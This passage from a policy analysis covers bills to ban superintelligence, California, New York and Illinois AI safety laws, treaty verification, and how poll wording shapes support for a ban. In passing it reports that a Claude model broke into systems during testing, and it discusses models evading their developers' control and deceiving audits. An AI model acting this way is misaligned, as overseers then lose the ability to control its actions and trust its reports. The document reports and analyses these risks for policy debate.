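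Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to persuade independent experts that their systems won't cause them. He compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Ball rightly called this a licensing regime. Tegmark answers the charge of vagueness by replacing the ban with a requirement for evidence, which would have the same effect as a ban for as long as no company could meet it.

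The bill combines the two approaches. Its approval process resembles Tegmark's scheme, while its permanent ban still needs a definition of superintelligence. If the department refused every system that might escape control, the permanent ban would affect only a superintelligence that someone had shown to be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow that system once scientists and the public agreed, but the bill would ban it unless Congress changed the law.

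One of Tegmark's examples was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The actual history supports his argument better. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies, and most were born outside the United States because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug for sale there.

Ball also doubted that companies could prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that a plane's parts and procedures meet detailed standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, and nobody has comparable standards for a system as general as a frontier model. Tegmark answered that nuclear regulators require a company to show that a reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that standard would still allow a meltdown about every 25 years, which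 is tolerable only because people survive meltdowns. A superintelligence would have to meet a far stricter standard, and researchers have no agreed way to calculate whether it does. Both men could cite this gap, Ball to argue that the demand is unreasonable and Tegmark to argue that nobody should build the system yet.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A ban could delay cures and other discoveries. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Tegmark pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to self-driving cars as technology that people can have without superintelligence. The possible delay is still a serious objection to a ban, because the general systems Ball described might discover far more than specialised tools.

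Whether a ban is worth the delay depends heavily on the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths if it went well, and that a ban would remove the whole risk of extinction. If the risk were 10%, the ban would save 820 million of today's 8.2 billion people on average, so it would be worth a delay of nearly 14 years. At Ball's 0.01% it would be worth a delay of about five days, and at 90%, more than 120 years. Counting future generations would justify much longer delays, while a ban that removed only half the risk would justify half the delay.

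Ball was more afraid of tyranny than of losing a race to China. He argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. That group would have a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments. He also expected industries threatened by AI to protect themselves through a licensing body, which might reject a harmless model because it could put people out of work.

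Tegmark said that some signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence had a similar fear about the absence of a ban, which was that a handful of technology companies would gain unprecedented power. A prohibition without exemptions would avoid both monopolies, but it would also prevent the experiments that Ball thinks are necessary to establish safety. Sanders and Casar avoid part of this problem by making the ban permanent, since nobody then needs to build a superintelligence to learn when to lift it. Their department would still have considerable power because it would decide which companies received charters. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the department to the risks on its list. Ball said he wouldn't be worried by a law under which the Supreme Court voted only on whether a new model was likely to take over the world, although he wouldn't support it.

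### China and a ban without a treaty

The most common objection in Washington is that China would build superintelligence first. Tegmark argues that a country can win a race for economic and military strength with AI tools that people control. He distinguishes this from a race to release something nobody can control, which he calls a suicide race. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build a system that might overthrow it. The party does value control, but its leaders might misjudge how dangerous a system was, as American companies might, or continue because they believed the United States was secretly doing the same.

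Whether a ban in one country lowers the risk depends on what other countries do and how careful they are. Suppose that without a ban an American company would certainly build superintelligence first, with probability *r* of extinction. With a ban, another country builds it with probability *q*, and the risk is then *s*. The ban lowers the risk if

q × s < r.

Suppose the extinction risk is 20% without a ban (r) and 30% if a less careful foreign developer builds superintelligence despite one (s). The ban then reduces the total risk as long as the chance that the foreign developer goes ahead (q) is below two-thirds. At q = 0.5 the total risk falls to 15%, and at q = 0.9 it rises to 27%. Yudkowsky and Soares think r and s are both close to 100%, so on their view a ban helps if there is any chance that nobody else goes ahead. People who trust American companies much more than Chinese ones will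 conclude that a ban increases the risk over a wide range of q.

MIRI, which Soares leads, doesn't consider domestic rules sufficient. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI's comment on an earlier and milder bill, argued that superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. It added that passing a domestic law would still show that the United States was serious and could lay a foundation for international coordination. The hope is that an American ban would reduce q in the formula, but it could increase q if a rival saw an opportunity to catch up.

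Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks before the bill appeared, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Someone who thinks a one-sided pause would waste America's lead could reasonably want a treaty first, but negotiating one may take longer than building superintelligence.

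National leaders have shown little support for a treaty. In the week the bill appeared, Trump repeated at the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI as a race that the United States was winning. Forkast reported that early in September all the G20 members, including China, had endorsed principles that advise against new regulators specifically for AI. Some legislators have shown more interest. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI is working with politicians in several countries on bans like one proposed in Britain.

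### How inspectors could check a treaty

Rival states would not rely on each other's word, so a treaty would need inspections. Yudkowsky's plan to track chips would help because large training runs need thousands of them, as well as a lot of electricity. A good data-centre chip in 2023 managed roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days, 1,000 chips for more than nine months, or 100 chips for about eight years. A small site that inspectors missed would therefore matter little, at least at first.

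The protection weakens as methods improve. If researchers cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year, after three years they would need only 1/27 as many. The 1,000 chips could then do in 11 days what had taken them more than nine months. Better chips would weaken the protection further. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the limit in response, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under inspection. A state could also hide research on new methods far more easily than a data centre.

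The precursor traits would be even harder to verify, because an inspector would need access to the model and a test the model could not fool. Audits cannot yet rule out serious deception by a developer. A first treaty would probably have to limit chips and training runs rather than traits.

### Coverage, detection and the power to stop

A ban would cover American developers whether or not they volunteer, as audits require, but it would not cover foreign ones. Its penalties would give officials far more power to stop a system than any auditor has. How easily officials could detect a violation depends on what the law forbids. They would only have to notice a large training run to enforce the pause, but to enforce the ban on precursor traits they would have to find the same hidden dangers as auditors.

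The figures in the table are invented, like the earlier ones. They are based on the assumptions that 70% of potential catastrophes would come from American developers and that a treaty would cover most of the rest.

| Illustrative case | Covered | Detected | Reported | Stopped | Catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on precursor traits in the United States | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 36% |
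| Pause on large training runs in the United States | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 54% |
| Extra effect of a treaty on developers elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8% |

The top row would be the same for compulsory American audits backed by legal power. On these assumptions, a ban does better than an audit only where officials can enforce it without recognising the danger. But the bill's pause is temporary, and after it ends the result depends on whether the department makes companies prove that their systems are safe. The treaty adds little because foreign projects are harder to find and much harder to stop. If inspectors and governments could raise the chances of finding and stopping them to 0.9 each, the treaty would add 18 percentage points instead of eight.

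A permanent ban would also have to keep working, because even a small yearly chance that someone evaded it and caused a disaster would add up over time. Supporters can reply that a ban would give researchers time to solve alignment, which would lower the risk from anyone who did evade it.

### A narrower bill

Casar has begun to promote a narrower bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement (RSI). On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI". He later said that this "skinny bill" should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

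A ban on recursive self-improvement would target the process that many people expect to produce superintelligence and would not affect ordinary chatbots, but it would need a careful definition. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and doesn't define it. Every frontier developer already uses AI to write research code, so the skinny bill would have to distinguish this from AI building its successors without human understanding. Amodei also wants to draw that distinction. A loose definition would let companies carry on much as before, while a strict one would stop most frontier research and make the skinny bill nearly as hard to pass as the one it replaced.

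## What state AI safety laws kept and dropped

Congress has passed neither the Sanders-Casar bill nor a milder safety law for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a milder law since September 2025, and all three laws are weaker than California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024. This pattern gives only limited support to the advice to ask for less, because the bills also faced different governors and opponents, and because Illinois adopted annual audits with only five votes against, after the other two states had rejected them.

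The table compares SB 1047, as California's legislature passed it, with the three laws.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Removed before passage | Removed before passage | Every year from 2028 |
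| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Removed after passage | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

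### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The first version required a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains this as a reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one. By June, the bill instead required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk and, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final version asked only for "reasonable care". It brought audits forward to 2026 but made them annual checks, so an auditor could no longer hold up a release.

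The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was still demanding. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and had to write a safety protocol. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", the developer could not release it and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or complying with the law. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, damages or a fine.

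Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons such as germs or nuclear bombs, or either mass casualties or $500 million of damage from certain other causes. These included a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition did not mention extinction, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opened with a letter from AI company employees who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee called the bill a strong framework against that danger, but said that its requirements were "not onerous" and that it neither banned large models nor created a licensing system. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade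 group.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

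Commentators put more weight on the industry's opposition. The Los Angeles Times mentioned it in the headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) mentions major lobbying campaigns by technology companies. The Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation", according to CalChamber (2024). Senator Wiener complained in a statement from his office that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. Mowshowitz answered the message line by line on his blog, thezvi, and wrote that the bill would mostly have required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

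Newsom's later decisions make his objection about size look less important. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does no more about small, dangerous models than SB 1047 did. He may have worried less about a badly placed threshold because the duties above it were lighter. That would be consistent with his veto message, but it would also mean that how demanding the duties were mattered more to him than where the threshold was set.

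### How SB 53 lost its audits

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI, which published its final report in June 2025. The state Senate had already voted 37–0 for Wiener's SB 53, a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that Wiener expanded the bill in July to cover transparency. Because the Senate voted before this expansion, the unanimous vote doesn't show how much support the safety provisions had.

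The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on July 16, describes committee amendments that added yearly audits to the bill. Developers would have to hire outside auditors to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The committee acted on the expert group's recommendation, and it delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

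The audit section lasted about seven weeks. Stanford Law School (2025) still listed it in an analysis dated August 26, but the September 5 version of the bill omitted it. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally and could send confidential summaries to the state instead.

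The July amendments would already have required a developer only to disclose whether it could shut down a model, not to have that ability.

Anthropic supported the narrowed bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators made further changes, though some groups may not have had time to update their positions. The final votes were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

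The description of the danger changed much less than the duties. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which describes loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did. The law treats an event that kills everyone the same way as one that kills 51 people.

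### New York's version

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill would have required a safety plan, an outside review of that plan and reports of serious incidents. It would also have protected employees who raised concerns. A New York State Senate press release listed loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks.

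Accounts differ on when the bill lost its audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that they were dropped in negotiations after the legislature had passed the bill with them included. But MultiState reported in the week of the vote that recent amendments had already removed the audits and the employee protections. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025) lists amendments on June 3 and June 9 and the Senate vote on June 12, which fits MultiState's account. The audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. The AI publication Transformer, quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), attributed their removal to industry opposition.

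The bill the legislature passed would still have banned developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing almost all of it with the wording of SB 53. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill in return for signing it, and the legislature passes the changes afterwards. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new state office to oversee AI, but lost the ban on unsafe releases.

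Hochul also replaced the bill's coverage test, which was based on the cost of computing power, with one that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the main duties. The new test could miss a dangerous developer, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it earns much revenue. It may also exclude some Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenues. The amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

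### Why Illinois got audits

Illinois began 2026 with two rival bills. OpenAI endorsed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes if they met basic transparency requirements. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. SB 3261 resembled the California and New York laws, and Fortune (2026) reported that it would also have made developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child.

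In May, OpenAI said it did not support the liability shield. It joined Anthropic in backing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. Legislators put the new text into a bill that had been idle since April 2025. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, 16 days after the sponsor filed the first amendment. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

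Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, said the bill's audits would be expensive for small companies and would break the understanding that three states would follow the same framework. The revenue threshold exempts most startups, but Kudon expected more of them to cross it as AI grew. The Republican leader in the Senate, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that amendments then specified who could carry out audits and what the audits should include. The amendments drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that had helped shape the bill. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

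The sponsors used fairly strong language about the danger without mentioning extinction. Senator Mary Edly-Allen spoke of preventing a catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The law copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that evades control. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, pointed to an attack on a water utility and to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. He compared the law to the safeguards governments used to make cars and aircraft safer without banning them.

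Like the audits in Illinois, SB 53's would have checked only whether companies followed their own plans, and they would have begun two years later. So a modest design and a delayed start don't explain why the Illinois requirement survived and California's didn't. OpenAI's support probably helped. Large developers already had to write safety plans for California, so the Illinois audit was a smaller addition than it would have been a year earlier. Mythos may also have helped by making the danger easier to believe.

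### What the Illinois auditors must check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and describe any important departures. The framework must explain how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority.

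The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

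A larger limitation is that a company can pass the audit with a dangerous model. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, says a developer might do everything in its framework and still release something risky. A vague framework makes the audit easier to pass, since nobody can check a promise that a company "may" consult outside experts. Illinois requires every large developer to undergo an audit, but that audit is shallower than even the lowest level Brundage and colleagues propose, which includes testing the model.

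TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to develop methods and that the law will encourage them to do so. That reply is reasonable for an audit that checks only whether a company followed its own procedures.

### Stopping a dangerous system or disclosing it

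None of the three laws directly forbids a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, but they do require a large developer to follow the framework it has published. If the developer commits in that framework not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, releasing one without them is illegal. But the developer chooses the threshold, and it can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has already loosened its safety policy.

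Fines add little pressure, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the main duties cover, earns $1 million in about 18 hours. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have had to pay up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. More importantly, a court could have ordered the developer to stop. This would have given somebody outside the company a way to act on what auditors found, although the attorney general would still have had to learn about the danger and convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

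The incident reporting rules have a similar weakness. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July draft would have included property damage. Illinois also uses the narrower definition. Claude's break-ins during testing probably wouldn't qualify unless someone was hurt, although officials would want that kind of early warning before a more capable system did the same thing. SB 1047 covered any incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might have covered the break-ins, depending on how a court interpreted Claude's instructions.

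Disclosure can still help. The laws forbid companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risks, and Illinois and California require regular summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. An official who reads one could warn the governor or the federal government, but someone would then need the power to act. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law based on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks. Disclosure alone isn't adequate for extinction risk, because a company could report the danger accurately and continue.

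In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, and Mythos later returned in limited form with added safeguards. The federal government can therefore stop a model in practice. This intervention was much stronger than anything the state laws provide for, but it depended on an administration choosing to intervene.

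### Congress and the power to override the states

By early December 2026, Congress had neither passed the FRONTIER Act nor overridden the state laws. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but removed it before the Senate passed the bill. President Trump later issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

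*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. A developer that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one national rule than several sets of state rules. Coordinated state laws partly solve this problem. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, and an audit of a company's safety practices in Illinois is likely to cover models that people use in the other 49 states.

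Preemption could therefore strengthen or weaken the present rules. A federal law that required testing and let the government block a release would add far more protection than it displaced. But a federal law that required only published frameworks, and stopped states from asking for more, would cancel the Illinois audits before they began. That would leave less protection than passing no federal law, though legislators who wanted only to pass something could count it as a success.

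### Whether milder bills passed because they were milder

SB 1047 and SB 53 make the most informative comparison, because they had the same author and many of the same opponents, and reached the same governor, Newsom, only a year apart. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the release ban and the audits, and Newsom signed it. The lighter duties very probably helped, but other things had also changed. Newsom had an expert report he had requested, which answered his complaint about evidence, and Congress had just considered stopping states from regulating AI.

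The comparison is much less useful for judging how to describe the danger. Both bills defined the harm similarly, though the later one referred more plainly to a model escaping control. The committee's language became milder. Its analyses of SB 53 mentioned pandemics and disrupted infrastructure, while its analysis of the earlier bill had quoted a warning of extinction. But the duties in SB 53 were also milder, so nobody can tell from the result whether the change in language mattered.

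Legislators were also less cautious than the final laws suggest. The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that banned unreasonably dangerous releases, and the governors blocked those bans. Campaigners who conclude that elected politicians generally reject strong measures overlook those votes. Industry lobbying may have influenced a single governor more than two chambers of legislators, or governors may worry more about driving companies out of the state.

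Being moderate has not been enough to get a bill through Congress. The four state bills differed in strength, but all of them, even SB 1047, were moderate, so they provide no direct evidence about how a state legislature would treat a ban on superintelligence.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that modest laws might lead to stronger ones or become the long-term standard. Bores saw New York's law as a step toward stronger ones and said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Illinois then went further by adding audits, but its requirement starts later and covers less than the one California's legislature had passed nearly two years before. None of the three states has restored the shutdown requirement or the ban on dangerous releases.

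## How poll wording changes support for a ban

Two polls seem to contradict each other on how popular a ban is. In June 2026, 21% of likely US voters chose a ban in a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a research firm that favours public oversight of AI. In September, 68% told the polling firm Data for Progress that they supported the Sanders-Casar bill. Most of the gap comes from what the pollsters asked, though opinion may also have shifted a little over the summer.

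### Two questions about a ban

Data for Progress, a progressive firm, questioned more than 1,300 likely voters and published the results on September 9. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause, Ban* (2026) paraphrases the question as whether they would support or oppose a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Overall, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support ranging from 63% among Republicans to 72% among Democrats. The sponsors had announced the bill six days before but did not unveil it for another two weeks, so these voters were judging a short description. They could not consider the bill's list of precursor traits, which might outlaw models they already use.

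The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. It recruited them from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints the full wording of three policies, which the institute offered two at a time:

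- No regulation: AI systems would face no regulatory requirements. Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models would face no additional rules.
- Regulatory guardrails: companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. The models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including the creation of bioweapons and AI evading human control.
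- Ban: building AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal for the time being. Companies could build them only after further research had proved that they would be safe.

The table shows the results, with two related questions from the same survey.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
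| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% to 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% to 24% | 14% |

### How the answers fit together

A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation, and guardrails when the alternative is a ban. If Data for Progress then asks whether she supports the Sanders-Casar bill and doesn't mention guardrails, she may well say yes without having changed her mind.

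If 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation and 66% chose guardrails over the ban, at least 29% (63 + 66 − 100) did both. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because it would be 29% only if everyone who didn't choose the ban over no regulation chose guardrails over the ban.

The two proposals also differ in content. The institute's ban covers every system more powerful than today's, even a slightly better chatbot due next month, so it is closer to a pause on all frontier AI than to a ban on superintelligence. Someone who fears superintelligence but wants the better chatbot could reasonably reject it. But the Sanders-Casar bill would also pause advanced AI, and its ban on superintelligence is permanent, so neither proposal is simply milder. The institute's ban still won 63% against no regulation, only five points less than the bill. This suggests that the low figure of 21%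 is due more to offering guardrails as an alternative than to the ban's content.

In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8% disagreed. At least 61% of voters agreed with this position but did not choose the ban over guardrails, even though the position is close to the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. One reason is that the position concerns only AI smarter than humans, not everything better than today's models. It also describes what companies should do, without making anything illegal. And the guardrails option included preventing AI from evading human control, so a voter who wanted only controllable AI could reasonably expect guardrails to provide it.

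The poll's wording more or less assumes that guardrails would be adequate. The guardrails option describes the result the rules are meant to achieve, but researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that result for a superintelligence. The 66% who chose this option preferred effective guardrails to a ban, but the poll doesn't show what they would want if they thought the guardrails might fail.

The guardrails were also compulsory. Voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, almost as wide a margin as guardrails had over the ban, and company-led standards did little better than voluntary review. The survey supports the claim that voters prefer mandatory safety rules to both voluntary review and a ban. It does not show that voluntary audits are more popular than a ban, because the institute did not ask voters to choose between the two.

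### The same ban with two alternatives

Two of the institute's questions about data centres isolate the effect of the alternative, because they used identical wording for a ban on companies building new data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails.

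The proposed ban had not changed and the whole survey took two days, so the 19-point fall in support almost certainly came from the alternative. Support fell by 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents. But the alternative packaged its guardrails with transparency rules and job protections such as retraining, so some voters may have chosen it for the retraining and cared little about AI safety.

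*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) interprets support for the ban on more powerful AI as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. The data-centre result fits that interpretation only partly, since 38% still wanted a ban when the alternative was rules. Support for the AI ban fell much further, by 42 points, when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. Many people probably oppose data centres because of their electricity use or noise, which rules about AI would not fix.

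Navigator Research found a similar preference for conditions when it tested arguments about data centres. An argument for building them in a way that protects consumers and the environment scored a net +44, while one for slowing or stopping construction scored +4. The second argument also attacked technology billionaires, so the difference in policy may not explain the whole gap.

### Other bans and other alternatives

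Support for a ban can depend as much on what it would prohibit as on the alternative offered. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, asked Americans to choose between regulating AI and banning further research on it. According to The Greek Courier (2026), regulation won by 62% to 18%, close to the AI Policy Institute's result. When the alternative was unregulated development, Searchlight's ban got only 30% and narrowly lost, while the AI Policy Institute's ban won by 46 points. The Searchlight poll was several months older, and support for a ban may have grown since. More likely, the results differed because a ban on all further research sounds much more drastic than a halt on more powerful systems until someone proves them safe.

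Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico on September 13 to 15, 2026, days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The question offered no middle option, but it gave a reason for each side, which may be why the pause did worse than the AI Policy Institute's ban did against no regulation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) notes that the pause led by 58% to 28% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, but by only 44% to 40% among Trump voters.

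A middle option reduces support for stopping. Quinnipiac University gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development in a poll published on September 30, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded from a September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner could accurately say that 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents want to slow or stop AI, while an opponent could accurately say that 70% did not choose to stop it.

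A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had released a poll with its Statement on Superintelligence. The research firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% thought either that nobody should ever develop such AI (30%) or that developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The 64% is the relevant figure for a conditional prohibition like the Statement's, but only the 30% clearly endorsed a permanent ban like the Sanders-Casar bill's. Some of the 68% who supported the bill may therefore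 have done so for the sake of the pause.

Respondents in that poll could also approve of more than one approach. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that AI was safe. More than a third must have supported both, which makes sense for people who simply want more caution, even though developers can't pause and keep developing AI slowly at the same time.

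The table puts the main results side by side. The figures come from different samples and dates, so small differences mean little.

| Pollster or sponsor | Proposal | Alternative offered | For the proposal | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Temporary pause and permanent ban on superintelligence | None, only "oppose" | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on AI more powerful than today's until proved safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
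| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks | Continue for the benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Searchlight Institute | Ban on further AI research | Unregulated development | 30% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until someone can evaluate safety | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% | 47% for slowing down |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on AI more powerful than today's until proved safe | Guardrails | 21% | 66% |

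### Choosing a policy and rating it

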